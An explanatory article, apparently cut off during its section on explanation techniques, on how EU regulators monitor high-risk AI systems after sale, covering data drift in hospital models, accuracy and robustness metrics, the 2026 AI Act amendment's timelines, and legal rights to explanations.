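# How regulators detect deficiencies in the safety, accuracy, robustness and explainability of high-risk AI, and when they may inspect or warn

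## What public monitoring of high-risk AI is for

In public monitoring of high-risk AI, state authorities check AI systems already in use whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They gather reports and performance data and look for signs that a system falls short of the level that the law or its maker set. If the signs are strong enough, they inspect the system, and then they may warn its users or order the maker to fix or withdraw it. The idea comes from product safety, where governments have long monitored cars, medicines and medical devices after sale. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, amended in July 2026, contains the most detailed rules for AI.

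### Why checks before sale are not enough

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Before selling it, the maker tested it on records from several hospitals, and it identified urgent patients as often as promised. Three years later, two large care homes have opened nearby, and the hospital's patients are much older. Older people with a serious infection often arrive without a fever, but the system learned from younger patients, so it puts some of these older patients at the back of the queue. The software has not changed and would still pass the maker's original test.

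The hospital is made up, but most of what goes wrong in it also appears in records from real hospitals. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data from intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital in 2008–2010. They then tested it on patients from 2017–2019. They calculated that among 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the model would miss one more case than it would have among patients from 2008–2010.

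A model's performance can worsen even when the patients stay the same. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the use of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of tests for BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, changed. The model then became much worse at identifying which patients with diseases of the nervous system were likely to die. Its AUROC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell by 0.26. When two of the other hospitals upgraded a different heart test, the researchers detected no shift in the data. A check before sale probably could not have distinguished the harmful change from the harmless one.

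A change in setting can lead a model to raise more false alarms rather than miss patients. During the first wave of COVID-19, far fewer people came to the emergency department in Southampton, and those who did were sicker. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model for predicting admission at triage performed slightly worse in this period because it raised more false alarms. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because there were too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) links that episode to a possible change in the mix of patients.

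In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on triage records from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital near Perth, Australia, and ran it on 455,496 visits from the following six years. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, and it identified a larger share of the patients whom the hospital admitted. But its forecast of how many beds the hospital would need, which had been almost exact, was now wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. An inspector who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the model was improving.

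Guo and colleagues tried several algorithms designed to make models withstand change, and none did reliably better than ordinary training on the same years. Retraining on newer data did help in Perth, where a fresh model every six months cut the bed error to about 4, but somebody still has to notice that a model needs retraining.

A public authority should do this monitoring because it can pool reports from many hospitals, compel the maker to hand over its records, and tell hospitals that have not yet had a problem. On a single ward, one more missed patient in eleven is hard to notice, and staff will reasonably put it down to chance. The maker could see the pattern across all its customers if they send it their data, but it could lose sales from what it finds. Checks before sale are still useful because they keep out systems that never worked.

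### Four properties and five kinds of participant

Authorities look for shortfalls in safety, accuracy, robustness and explainability. A system is safe if using it does not expose people to an unacceptable risk of harm. It is accurate if its outputs are right as often as they should be. It is robust if it keeps performing when its inputs are noisy, unusual or unlike those its maker used to develop it. It is explainable if the people who use it or are affected by it can find out why it produced a particular output.

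A system is deficient when its safety, accuracy, robustness or explainability falls below the level set by the law, a standard or the maker's own declaration. Deficiencies tend to occur together. The triage system above is not robust to a change in population, so it is inaccurate for its new patients and therefore unsafe. If the nurse cannot see why a confused 85-year-old got a low score, the mistake is also harder to catch.

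The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the roles under the AI Act. The company that develops the triage system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A notified body is an independent organisation that the state designates to assess certain systems before sale. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks products already on the market and can order corrections. Each member state appoints at least one. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to it, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

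Biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone AI systems that notified bodies assess before sale, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the legislature's reasons for the 2026 amendment. Stand-alone systems are those that are not part of a product already covered by EU safety law. Providers check all other stand-alone systems themselves, which makes monitoring after sale more important.

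The fifth participant is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since the amendment, it alone has supervised AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It has its own inspection powers over both groups. The first group has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, so national authorities would normally still supervise a triage system sold as a medical device.

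Other countries divide this work differently. The United States leaves most of it to each sector's regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, while South Korea has a single framework law for AI, administered by a central ministry. In China, the state itself is responsible for monitoring and early warning.

### From a definition to a correction

Monitoring runs in a cycle, which the triage system can illustrate. Lawmakers and authorities first have to define what counts as a deficiency, for example by deciding how many urgent patients the system may miss. Standards bodies then turn the definition into tests and thresholds that every provider can apply in the same way. Once the system is in use, providers must collect and review experience from its use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, and report serious incidents such as a death. Hospitals and patients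 can also submit complaints.

The authority tries to detect deficiencies from this material. If it finds good enough grounds, it inspects, which may mean asking for the provider's documents or visiting its premises. It may also test the system, for instance on recent patients from the hospital where the problem appeared. If the test confirms the problem, the authority warns other hospitals or orders the provider to correct the system, restrict its use or take it off the market. The last step is to revise the standard test. If it didn't include 85-year-olds without fever, somebody should add them so that the next provider faces a better check before sale. These steps will not always happen in this order. After a death, an authority may well want to warn hospitals before it has tested anything.

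The phrase "early warning" is confusing because people use it for two different points in the cycle. Duckworth and colleagues use it for a change in the data that alerts a hospital to a possible problem. For example, the model may rely less on vital signs, which could mean that nurses are too busy to record them. Such a change is a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a deficiency but does not prove one. A warning is a notice that an authority sends to the provider, the users, other authorities or the public.

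Signals and warnings call for different standards of proof. Checking a false signal takes an official a few hours, so it makes sense to follow up many that come to nothing, and an authority that waits for proof before it looks into a signal will look too late. A false warning may lead hospitals to switch off a system that was helping them, and it can badly damage a provider that did nothing wrong. If an authority issues a warning for every signal, people will soon stop acting on its warnings.

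### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

One of the two ways an AI system can become high-risk under the AI Act is through product safety law. This route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route (official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A component now counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission is to add matching requirements to the machinery rules instead.

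The other route is a list of uses, which covers what are usually called stand-alone systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* sets out its eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The entries are fairly specific. For example, those under essential services include credit scoring and emergency patient triage but not the detection of financial fraud.

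Triage can fall under both routes. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and a passage quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems* notes that triage systems "may qualify as medical devices". Article 113 of the amended Act now gives the two routes different starting dates and does not settle which date applies to a system that falls under both.

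| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, governance, general-purpose models and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including market surveillance |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
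| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set the dates for the high-risk rules. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 27 July as the date it entered into force, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would otherwise have started. The amendment delayed those rules by sixteen months and the rules for AI in products by a year. The legislature delayed them because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were behind schedule, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

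However, the amendment did not change the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so authorities have had their surveillance powers since then, but most of the duties they are meant to enforce do not yet bind anyone. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's briefing, lists the rules that can be enforced so far: those on prohibited practices, general-purpose models, transparency and the promotion of AI literacy. The list does not include the requirements on accuracy and robustness. An authority that heard about the triage system today could not hold the provider to the AI Act's own requirements, but it might still be able to step in on the ground that the system poses a risk, or under medical device law if it is a medical device.

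The duty to report serious incidents illustrates the gap. It falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the rules the amendment postponed include those that determine which systems are high-risk. On a plain reading, no provider of a stand-alone system has to report anything under this article until December 2027.

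Even then, many systems will fall outside the high-risk rules, which will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before that date, so later copies of an unchanged design can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, but other older systems have no deadline.

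This exemption can protect systems that have the problem monitoring is meant to detect. In the triage case, the patients changed while the design stayed the same, so a system that failed the same way would remain exempt. The amendment also leaves open whether retraining on newer patients counts as a significant change of design. If it does, a provider has a reason not to retrain an ageing model, even though retraining nearly halved the bed error in Perth.

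## Defining safety, accuracy and robustness so that a deficiency can be measured

The AI Act does not set a number for how many urgent patients a hospital's triage system may miss before somebody has to act. It requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life (European Commission, *Article 15*). In EU product law, legislators usually describe the result they want and leave the technical detail to standards. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes it as uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

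An authority therefore has to measure a system against something else, such as the provider's own figure, a threshold in a standard, or the performance of comparable systems or people.

The provider's figure is the easiest to enforce. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Suppose the triage provider declared that its system identifies 90% of urgent patients, and an authority finds that it identifies only 80% among the kind of patients it was intended for. The authority has found a deficiency without arguing about what "appropriate" means. But the provider chooses the figure, so a cautious provider can declare one low enough that its system never falls short.

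A threshold in a standard would be the same for every provider, but the European standards are at an early stage. The standards bodies had planned a single standard for accuracy and robustness but have since split it in two. The project page *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. The accuracy standard is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to state how many cases of sepsis a triage system may miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to prescribe a procedure and leave providers, and ultimately the authorities, to set the threshold.

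That makes comparison with similar products important. If three competing triage systems miss 5% of urgent patients and a fourth misses 15%, its provider will struggle to call that rate appropriate, whatever accuracy was stated in the instructions for use. An authority can use the declared figure to check whether the product performs as stated, and the comparison to check whether the stated performance is good enough.

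### Measuring accuracy when the condition is rare

In machine learning, "accuracy" means the share of a system's answers that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly, to mean how well a system does the job its provider designed it for. Accuracy in the narrow sense can be very misleading. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program answering "no melanoma" for everybody could score about as well.

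Four other measures are more informative:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who really have the condition.
- Calibration is the match between the probabilities a system gives and what then happens. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it rates at 20% risk will turn out to have the condition.

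Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each run the same sepsis alert, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, on 10,000 patients.

| | Hospital where 10% have sepsis | Hospital where 1% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 100 |
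| Correct alerts | 900 | 90 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alerts | 450 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 900 of 1,350, or 67% | 90 of 585, or 15% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 94.5% | 94.95% |

The same software gets two alerts in three right in the first hospital but fewer than one in six in the second. Yet the share of all its answers that are right, including those where it raises no alert, is slightly higher in the second hospital. A program that never raised an alert there would score 99% on that measure. To get two alerts in three right in the second hospital, the provider would have to raise specificity from 95% to about 99.5%.

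If a hospital complains that most alerts are false, the system may be deficient, or the hospital may have a smaller share of sick patients than the one where the provider tested the system. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on how common the condition is, so they are better figures to hold a provider to. They can still change when the type of patient changes, as they did in the triage example. Nurses, however, notice how often an alert is right (the positive predictive value), and they will start to ignore a system that is usually wrong. A useful declaration would therefore give sensitivity, specificity and the share of real cases in the test data.

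Calibration needs its own check because a system can lose it while other scores stay high. AUROC, the score that rose slightly in the Perth study, is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen non-case. If a fault halved every probability, the AUROC would not change because the ranking would stay the same, but a hospital that added up the probabilities to plan its beds would prepare half as many. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists calibration among its checks for Article 15.

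### The choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy requires value judgements in choosing the metric, the balance between kinds of error, the test data and the acceptance threshold. In their example of melanoma detection, a missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to a follow-up visit and some worry. A provider that reports only the share of correct answers treats the two errors as equally serious.

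A provider could instead count each miss as, say, ten false alerts. That is more honest, but it assumes that one can weigh a death against the efficient use of clinics, which some ethicists reject. Many providers avoid the question by reporting a combined score such as F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. In the first hospital above, the sepsis alert has an F1 of 0.77, with 100 missed patients and 450 false alerts. A second system with the values for sensitivity and positive predictive value swapped would have the same F1, but it would miss 333 patients and raise 74 false alerts. The first system is better only if a miss counts more than about 1.6 times as much as a false alert. An authority should therefore ask for the four raw counts (correct alerts, false alerts, misses and correct all-clears), because it can calculate F1 from them but cannot recover them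 from F1.

Test data can make a system look better than it is, in ways that are hard to see from outside. If a developer has several photographs of the same patient and splits them between the training and test sets, the score will be a poor measure of how the system performs on new patients. Developers usually try to give the test set the right proportions of each sex, age group and skin type. With few images, they may get each proportion right separately and still have hardly any dark-skinned women, so nobody would notice if the system failed for them.

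The acceptance threshold depends on what the system is for. If a hospital replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups with an AI system, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the system should outperform dermatologists. If the system only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. A threshold based on human performance also depends on whose performance is used, since the best dermatologist is much better than the average one. Every measurement also has a margin of error. If the threshold is 90% and the test gives a sensitivity of 91%, with a plausible range from 86% to 95%, somebody has to decide whether the system passes.

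The Act leaves these choices to providers but limits when they can make them. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they cannot run the test first and then pick the metric on which their system did well. They must also justify their metrics in the technical documentation, so an authority can at least see and challenge their judgements.

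### Three ways for a system to be fragile

ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so it helps to separate random faults, shifts in the input data and deliberate attacks.

A random fault might be a broken thermometer, a typing error that turns an age of 85 into 850, or a server that goes down. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to such faults and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. A shift is a lasting change in the inputs, like the arrival of older patients in the triage example. Some systems can cause their own shift. If a triage system keeps learning after sale, and nurses record the priority it suggested as the correct one, it will learn to repeat its own mistakes.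 Article 15 requires providers to guard against such feedback loops. In a deliberate attack, somebody corrupts the training data or alters an input so that the system produces a wrong result.

Faults and shifts occur with some frequency, so an average over realistic conditions is a sensible summary. But an attacker will search for the one input that fails, so an average is nearly useless for attacks, and the authority needs to know the worst case instead.

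The legal and technical categories differ slightly. Article 15 covers attacks in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity, while ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical methods, counts resistance to manipulated inputs as part of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats both robustness and cybersecurity as requirements for resilience against disruptions of performance. This seems right for testing. A car that misreads a stop sign is dangerous whether the cause is mud or a sticker designed to fool it. An authority still has to find out the cause, because the two fall under different paragraphs and need different repairs.

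The draft standard also distinguishes unusual inputs within a system's intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. A change in the proportions of inputs also counts as a robustness problem. If the developer expected equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men, measured performance may change. The provider defines the domain, so it has some control over which failures count against it. If the provider of a triage system writes "adults under 75" into its instructions, it can describe every failure on an older patient as misuse. An authority should check whether the stated domain matches the patients that hospitals actually have.

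### Testing robustness

To define the worst case, one first has to say how much the input may change. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on mathematical proof methods, gives the example of a photograph of a car that somebody rotates by up to 5 degrees. A system passes on that photograph only if it answers "car" at every angle in the range. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test cases on which the system passes in this strict sense:

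worst-case accuracy = share of test cases (x, y) for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x)

Here x is the original input, y the right answer, f the system, and B(x) the set of permitted variations of x. Because B(x) includes x itself, worst-case accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Worst-case accuracy can be interpreted only if B(x) is specified, since a system may withstand 5 degrees of rotation but fail at 10.

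The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI.

| Method | What the tester does | What the result can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures performance on normal and altered data | Whether a drop or failure rate stays below a threshold | Covers only the data in the test |
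| Formal | Tries to prove mathematically that the output holds for all permitted changes | A proof or a counterexample, but sometimes neither | Hard to apply to large networks |
| Empirical | Observes the system in field trials and asks experts to judge it | Whether behaviour is satisfactory in the situations tried | Another tester may not get the same result |

Statistical tests are the most common. In one version, the tester measures performance under normal and abnormal conditions and compares the drop with a threshold fixed beforehand. A bad system can do well on this test, because one that is right 60% of the time under all conditions has no drop at all. Authorities should therefore check both the drop and the overall level of performance. In another version, the tester makes one small change to each input, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, and counts how often the output changes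 when it should not. Under the draft standard, organisations are also meant to repeat their tests on fresh data once a system is in use, with the original thresholds, and more often where the risk is higher. The standard is still a draft, though ISO/IEC lists the vote on it as closed.

Only formal methods can provide guarantees, but most of these guarantees are narrow. A proof that a system recognises one photograph when it is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees does not cover other photographs. Proofs about all possible inputs are easier to formulate when each input has a clear meaning, such as a distance or speed in a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

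Combining a search for failures with a formal proof method gives both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs. The system gets some wrong as they are, and the search finds rotations that make it get others wrong, for 150 failures in all. The formal method proves that another 700 are safe and gives no result for the remaining 150. Worst-case accuracy is then between 70% and 85%. The search alone would show only that it is at most 85%, and a more skilful attacker might lower that figure.

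### Why an accurate system can be unsafe

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, in the version reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*. Applying this to the triage system starts with a hazard, a situation that could cause harm, such as a patient with sepsis waiting at the back of the queue. Severity is how bad the harm would be. The failure rate is how often the system creates the hazard, for example per 100,000 patients.

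Suppose two triage systems each handle 100,000 patients. System A gives the wrong priority to 1,000 of them and system B to 3,000, so A is more accurate. But 200 of A's mistakes send a patient with sepsis to the back of the queue, compared with only 20 of B's. Nearly all of B's other mistakes move up patients who could have waited. B's rate of dangerous failures is a tenth of A's, so most hospitals should prefer it, unless the extra patients at the front delay the urgent ones enough to cancel that advantage.

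Safety also depends on whether somebody notices a failure in time. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe how manufacturers of high-risk medical devices classify inspection risks by severity and likelihood of detection. A septic patient at the back of the queue is in less danger if a nurse re-examines everyone every half hour than if staff trust the system and have stopped checking. Buscemi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check that a system can hand control to a human when it fails. An authority that tests only the software will learn how often it fails but not how often those failures lead to harm.

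Technical standards for this are also unfinished. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists an international series on AI and functional safety as under development.

### Trade-offs, and why averages hide them

A provider can often improve one figure by making another worse. If it lowers the score at which the sepsis alert goes off, sensitivity rises and specificity falls; an alert that went off for every patient would have a sensitivity of 100%. Robustness involves a similar trade-off, because a network should ignore noise in its input but respond to informative changes, and it cannot always distinguish the two. A triage system that ignores a rise of half a degree in temperature will work well with an imprecise thermometer, but it may also miss the start of a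 fever.

Referring difficult cases to a nurse makes a system safer and raises its measured accuracy, because the system then decides only the easy ones. This is a good design if the hospital has enough nurses. But a declared accuracy of 97% means little unless the provider also discloses that the system referred a fifth of patients to a nurse.

Some trade-offs are between groups of people. Suppose the triage system identifies 95% of urgent patients under 75 and 70% of older ones. If a fifth of urgent patients are older, overall sensitivity is 90%, as the provider declared. When the care homes open and older people become three-fifths of urgent patients, overall sensitivity falls to 80%, although the system performs as before in each group. An authority with only the overall figure would see an unexplained decline. With the figures for both groups, it could have predicted the decline and objected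 to the 70% sensitivity before any older patient came to harm.

The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the technical documentation to include such figures, giving accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used, as well as overall accuracy. The usefulness of these figures depends on the choice of groups. A provider that reports results separately by sex and by age may still miss a failure that affects only older women, and the margin of error grows as the groups get smaller.

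### Whether one threshold can fit many uses

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "uniform thresholds cannot work" under the Act. High-risk systems include software that marks exams, scores borrowers and detects tumours, and a 5% error rate could be excellent for one of these uses and unacceptable for another.

This is a good argument against a single number for all high-risk AI, but it doesn't rule out setting one for each use. Manufacturers already do this when they inspect medical devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. For high-risk inspections, Zanon Diaz and colleagues give typical values of 95% confidence and 99% reliability. Roughly, the manufacturer must test enough items to be 95% sure that the inspection catches at least 99 defects in 100. The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical methods takes the same approach to robustness. It sets no general threshold but requires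 the organisation to choose one before the test, based on the task, the setting and existing good practice.

Thresholds set for each use work well for heart valves because engineers can largely agree on what a defective valve is and how bad it would be to miss one. In lending or hiring, setting a threshold means deciding how many suitable applicants may be rejected to make the process cheaper. Engineers have no special authority to decide that, and European standards bodies usually avoid such questions. Authorities could still insist on a minimum, such as requiring that the system perform no worse for any large group than the procedure it replaced. This would catch the clearest failures, though it would not establish what level of performance is appropriate.

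*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no checks from those that need judgement. An official can check from a desk whether a provider has documented its error rates, but deciding whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use requires somebody who knows the field. Authorities will probably find missing documents long before they challenge a threshold.

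### Systems built on general-purpose language models

Most of these measures assume that the provider built the model and that somebody knows the right answers. Often neither is true of a system built on another company's language model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on such a case. Their example system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant's fit, and produces a shortlist from which a recruiter chooses. The company that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for all of it, but may be unable to get the technical information about the language model needed to show compliance.

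Accuracy is harder to define here because there is often no ground-truth label, the correct answer against which to score an output. A biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, but nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, so the system's sensitivity can't be calculated directly. The provider can compare the system's shortlists with those of experienced recruiters, but this measures agreement with the recruiters, including any prejudices they have.

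Robustness is easier to test without labels, because the tester only has to compare outputs. The tester can reorder the sections of a CV or add a few typing errors and see whether the score changes. The draft ISO/IEC standard describes tests of this kind, and an authority could run them without access to the model's internals. But passing them shows only that the system is consistent, since a system that gave every applicant the same score would also pass them all.

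The worst case is harder to define for text than for photographs. A tester can limit a photograph's rotation to 5 degrees, but there is no obvious equivalent limit for a CV, which an applicant can reword in countless ways without changing its meaning. The tester has to choose a list of permitted changes, and the result holds only for that list. Formal proof is harder still because it requires an exact mathematical description of the network, which a company that rents access to a closed model does not have.

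A declared figure can also go out of date without any action by the provider. If the language-model company replaces its model with a new version, the recruitment company's accuracy figure no longer describes the system in use. Smaller changes can matter too. For example, the draft ISO/IEC standard recommends checking robustness again when a network moves to hardware with a different numerical precision. A recruitment company should therefore record which version of the model it tested and repeat the tests when the version changes. Its contract should oblige the supplier to announce such changes, because otherwise the company may first learn of one from a rejected applicant's complaint.

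## Judging whether a system can be explained well enough

A rejected applicant who complains about a recruitment system will usually ask why it gave a low score. The recruiter needs to know how far to rely on the scores, and an inspector needs to know which part of the system produced a mistake. An explanation that satisfies one of them can be useless to the others, so an authority has to decide who it is for before judging whether it is good enough.

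### What the law requires, and for whom

*Article 13* of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. For the triage system, the instructions would have to make clear whether a score of 0.82 means an 82% chance that the patient is urgent or only a place in a ranking. An authority could give the instructions to ten nurses and ask what they would do with such a score. If half of them misread it, the documentation is deficient, however long it is. But the provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so it could argue that a system with no such ability complies as long as nurses can interpret its scores.

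Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, patients have a separate right to demand from the hospital "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system (except one for critical infrastructure), significantly affects the patient, and in the patient's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital that says only that "the software assessed you" has not given an adequate explanation. But hospitals can pass on only what they know, so a poor answer may be the first sign that the provider's documentation is deficient.

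Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives a right to an explanation, and data protection law often does. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her showed very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal.

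The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the profile that led to the refusal. The words "actually applied" matter most for a regulator, because a clear and plausible explanation is still deficient if the system worked some other way.

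BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that this reading also applies to Article 86. The wording gives only modest support, since data protection law refers to "the logic involved" and Article 86 to the system's role. The argument from purpose is better, because nobody can make a useful complaint to a market surveillance authority without knowing what happened. The extension would also matter in practice, because the data protection right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions a nurse makes using the triage score.

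Inspectors need the detail that the Court thought unhelpful to a customer, including the formula. If a company claims that information a customer wants is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This does not settle what an AI inspector may demand, but the case shows that one document will rarely serve both customers and inspectors.

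Articles 13 and 86 also have different starting dates. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 13 is among the postponed high-risk rules, but Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Like the duty to report serious incidents, however, Article 86 may have little effect until the postponed rules start. In China, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a scholars' draft and not a law, would let people ask the provider for an explanation and have a human take part in a fresh decision.

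### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 contributes

The main international document on explainability is the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which defines it as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The specification treats users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people affected as audiences with different objectives, and it sorts explanation methods by what they can show and what access they need. A provider's claim that a system is "explainable" therefore gives little information unless it names the audience.

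A March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC also distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification gives reasons that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected it. For example, if a lender's system rejects an applicant because of her postcode, and the lender points out that her income was too low anyway, the lender has given a justification. This counts as an "explanation" under the draft's definition but would fail the Court's "actually applied" test. Authorities should therefore check whether a provider's explanation is a rationale or a justification.

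The specification gives guidance on choosing methods, but following it does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. Its annex on limitations sensibly covers over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, since a fluent explanation can make people trust a bad system.

### The main techniques

The simplest approach is to use a model that people can read. In a triage scorecard, a nurse might add three points for low blood pressure, two for confusion and one for an age over 75, and treat anyone with four or more points as urgent. The scorecard is deficient if trained nurses cannot work out the software's score by hand, or if the software does not use the published points. A list of 400 weights can be inspected, but nobody can follow it. Readable models can also perform worse. Punzi and colleagues note that matching weighted keywords in recruitment is comparatively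 transparent but captures little of what a CV means.

Feature attribution divides a single output among the inputs. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players:

contribution of feature i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)] over every order in which the features could be added

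Here S is the set of features already added, and v(S) is the score the system would give on average if it knew only those features. Suppose the average triage score is 0.20. Knowing only a patient's temperature raises it to 0.30, knowing only her blood pressure raises it to 0.50, and knowing both raises it to 0.82. Temperature adds 0.10 if it is added first and 0.32 if it is added second, so its contribution is the average, 0.21. Blood pressure adds 0.30 or 0.52, so its contribution is 0.41. The two contributions add up to the whole rise of 0.62.

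The arithmetic is exact, but v(S) depends on the values the software substitutes for the features left out of S. It often takes these values from other patients, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a newborn with dementia. With many features, there are also too many orders to try, so the software usually estimates the average. An attribution is deficient if the features it ranks highest have little effect on the output, or if the provider cannot say which patients served as the comparison.

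A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "with €200 more monthly income, we would have accepted you". This is close to what the Court suggested. An official can check the explanation by entering the changed application into the system. If the system still rejects it, the explanation is false. An explanation can also be true but misleading. If a different postcode would also have reversed the decision, a lender that mentions only income has left out the fact a regulator would most want to know.

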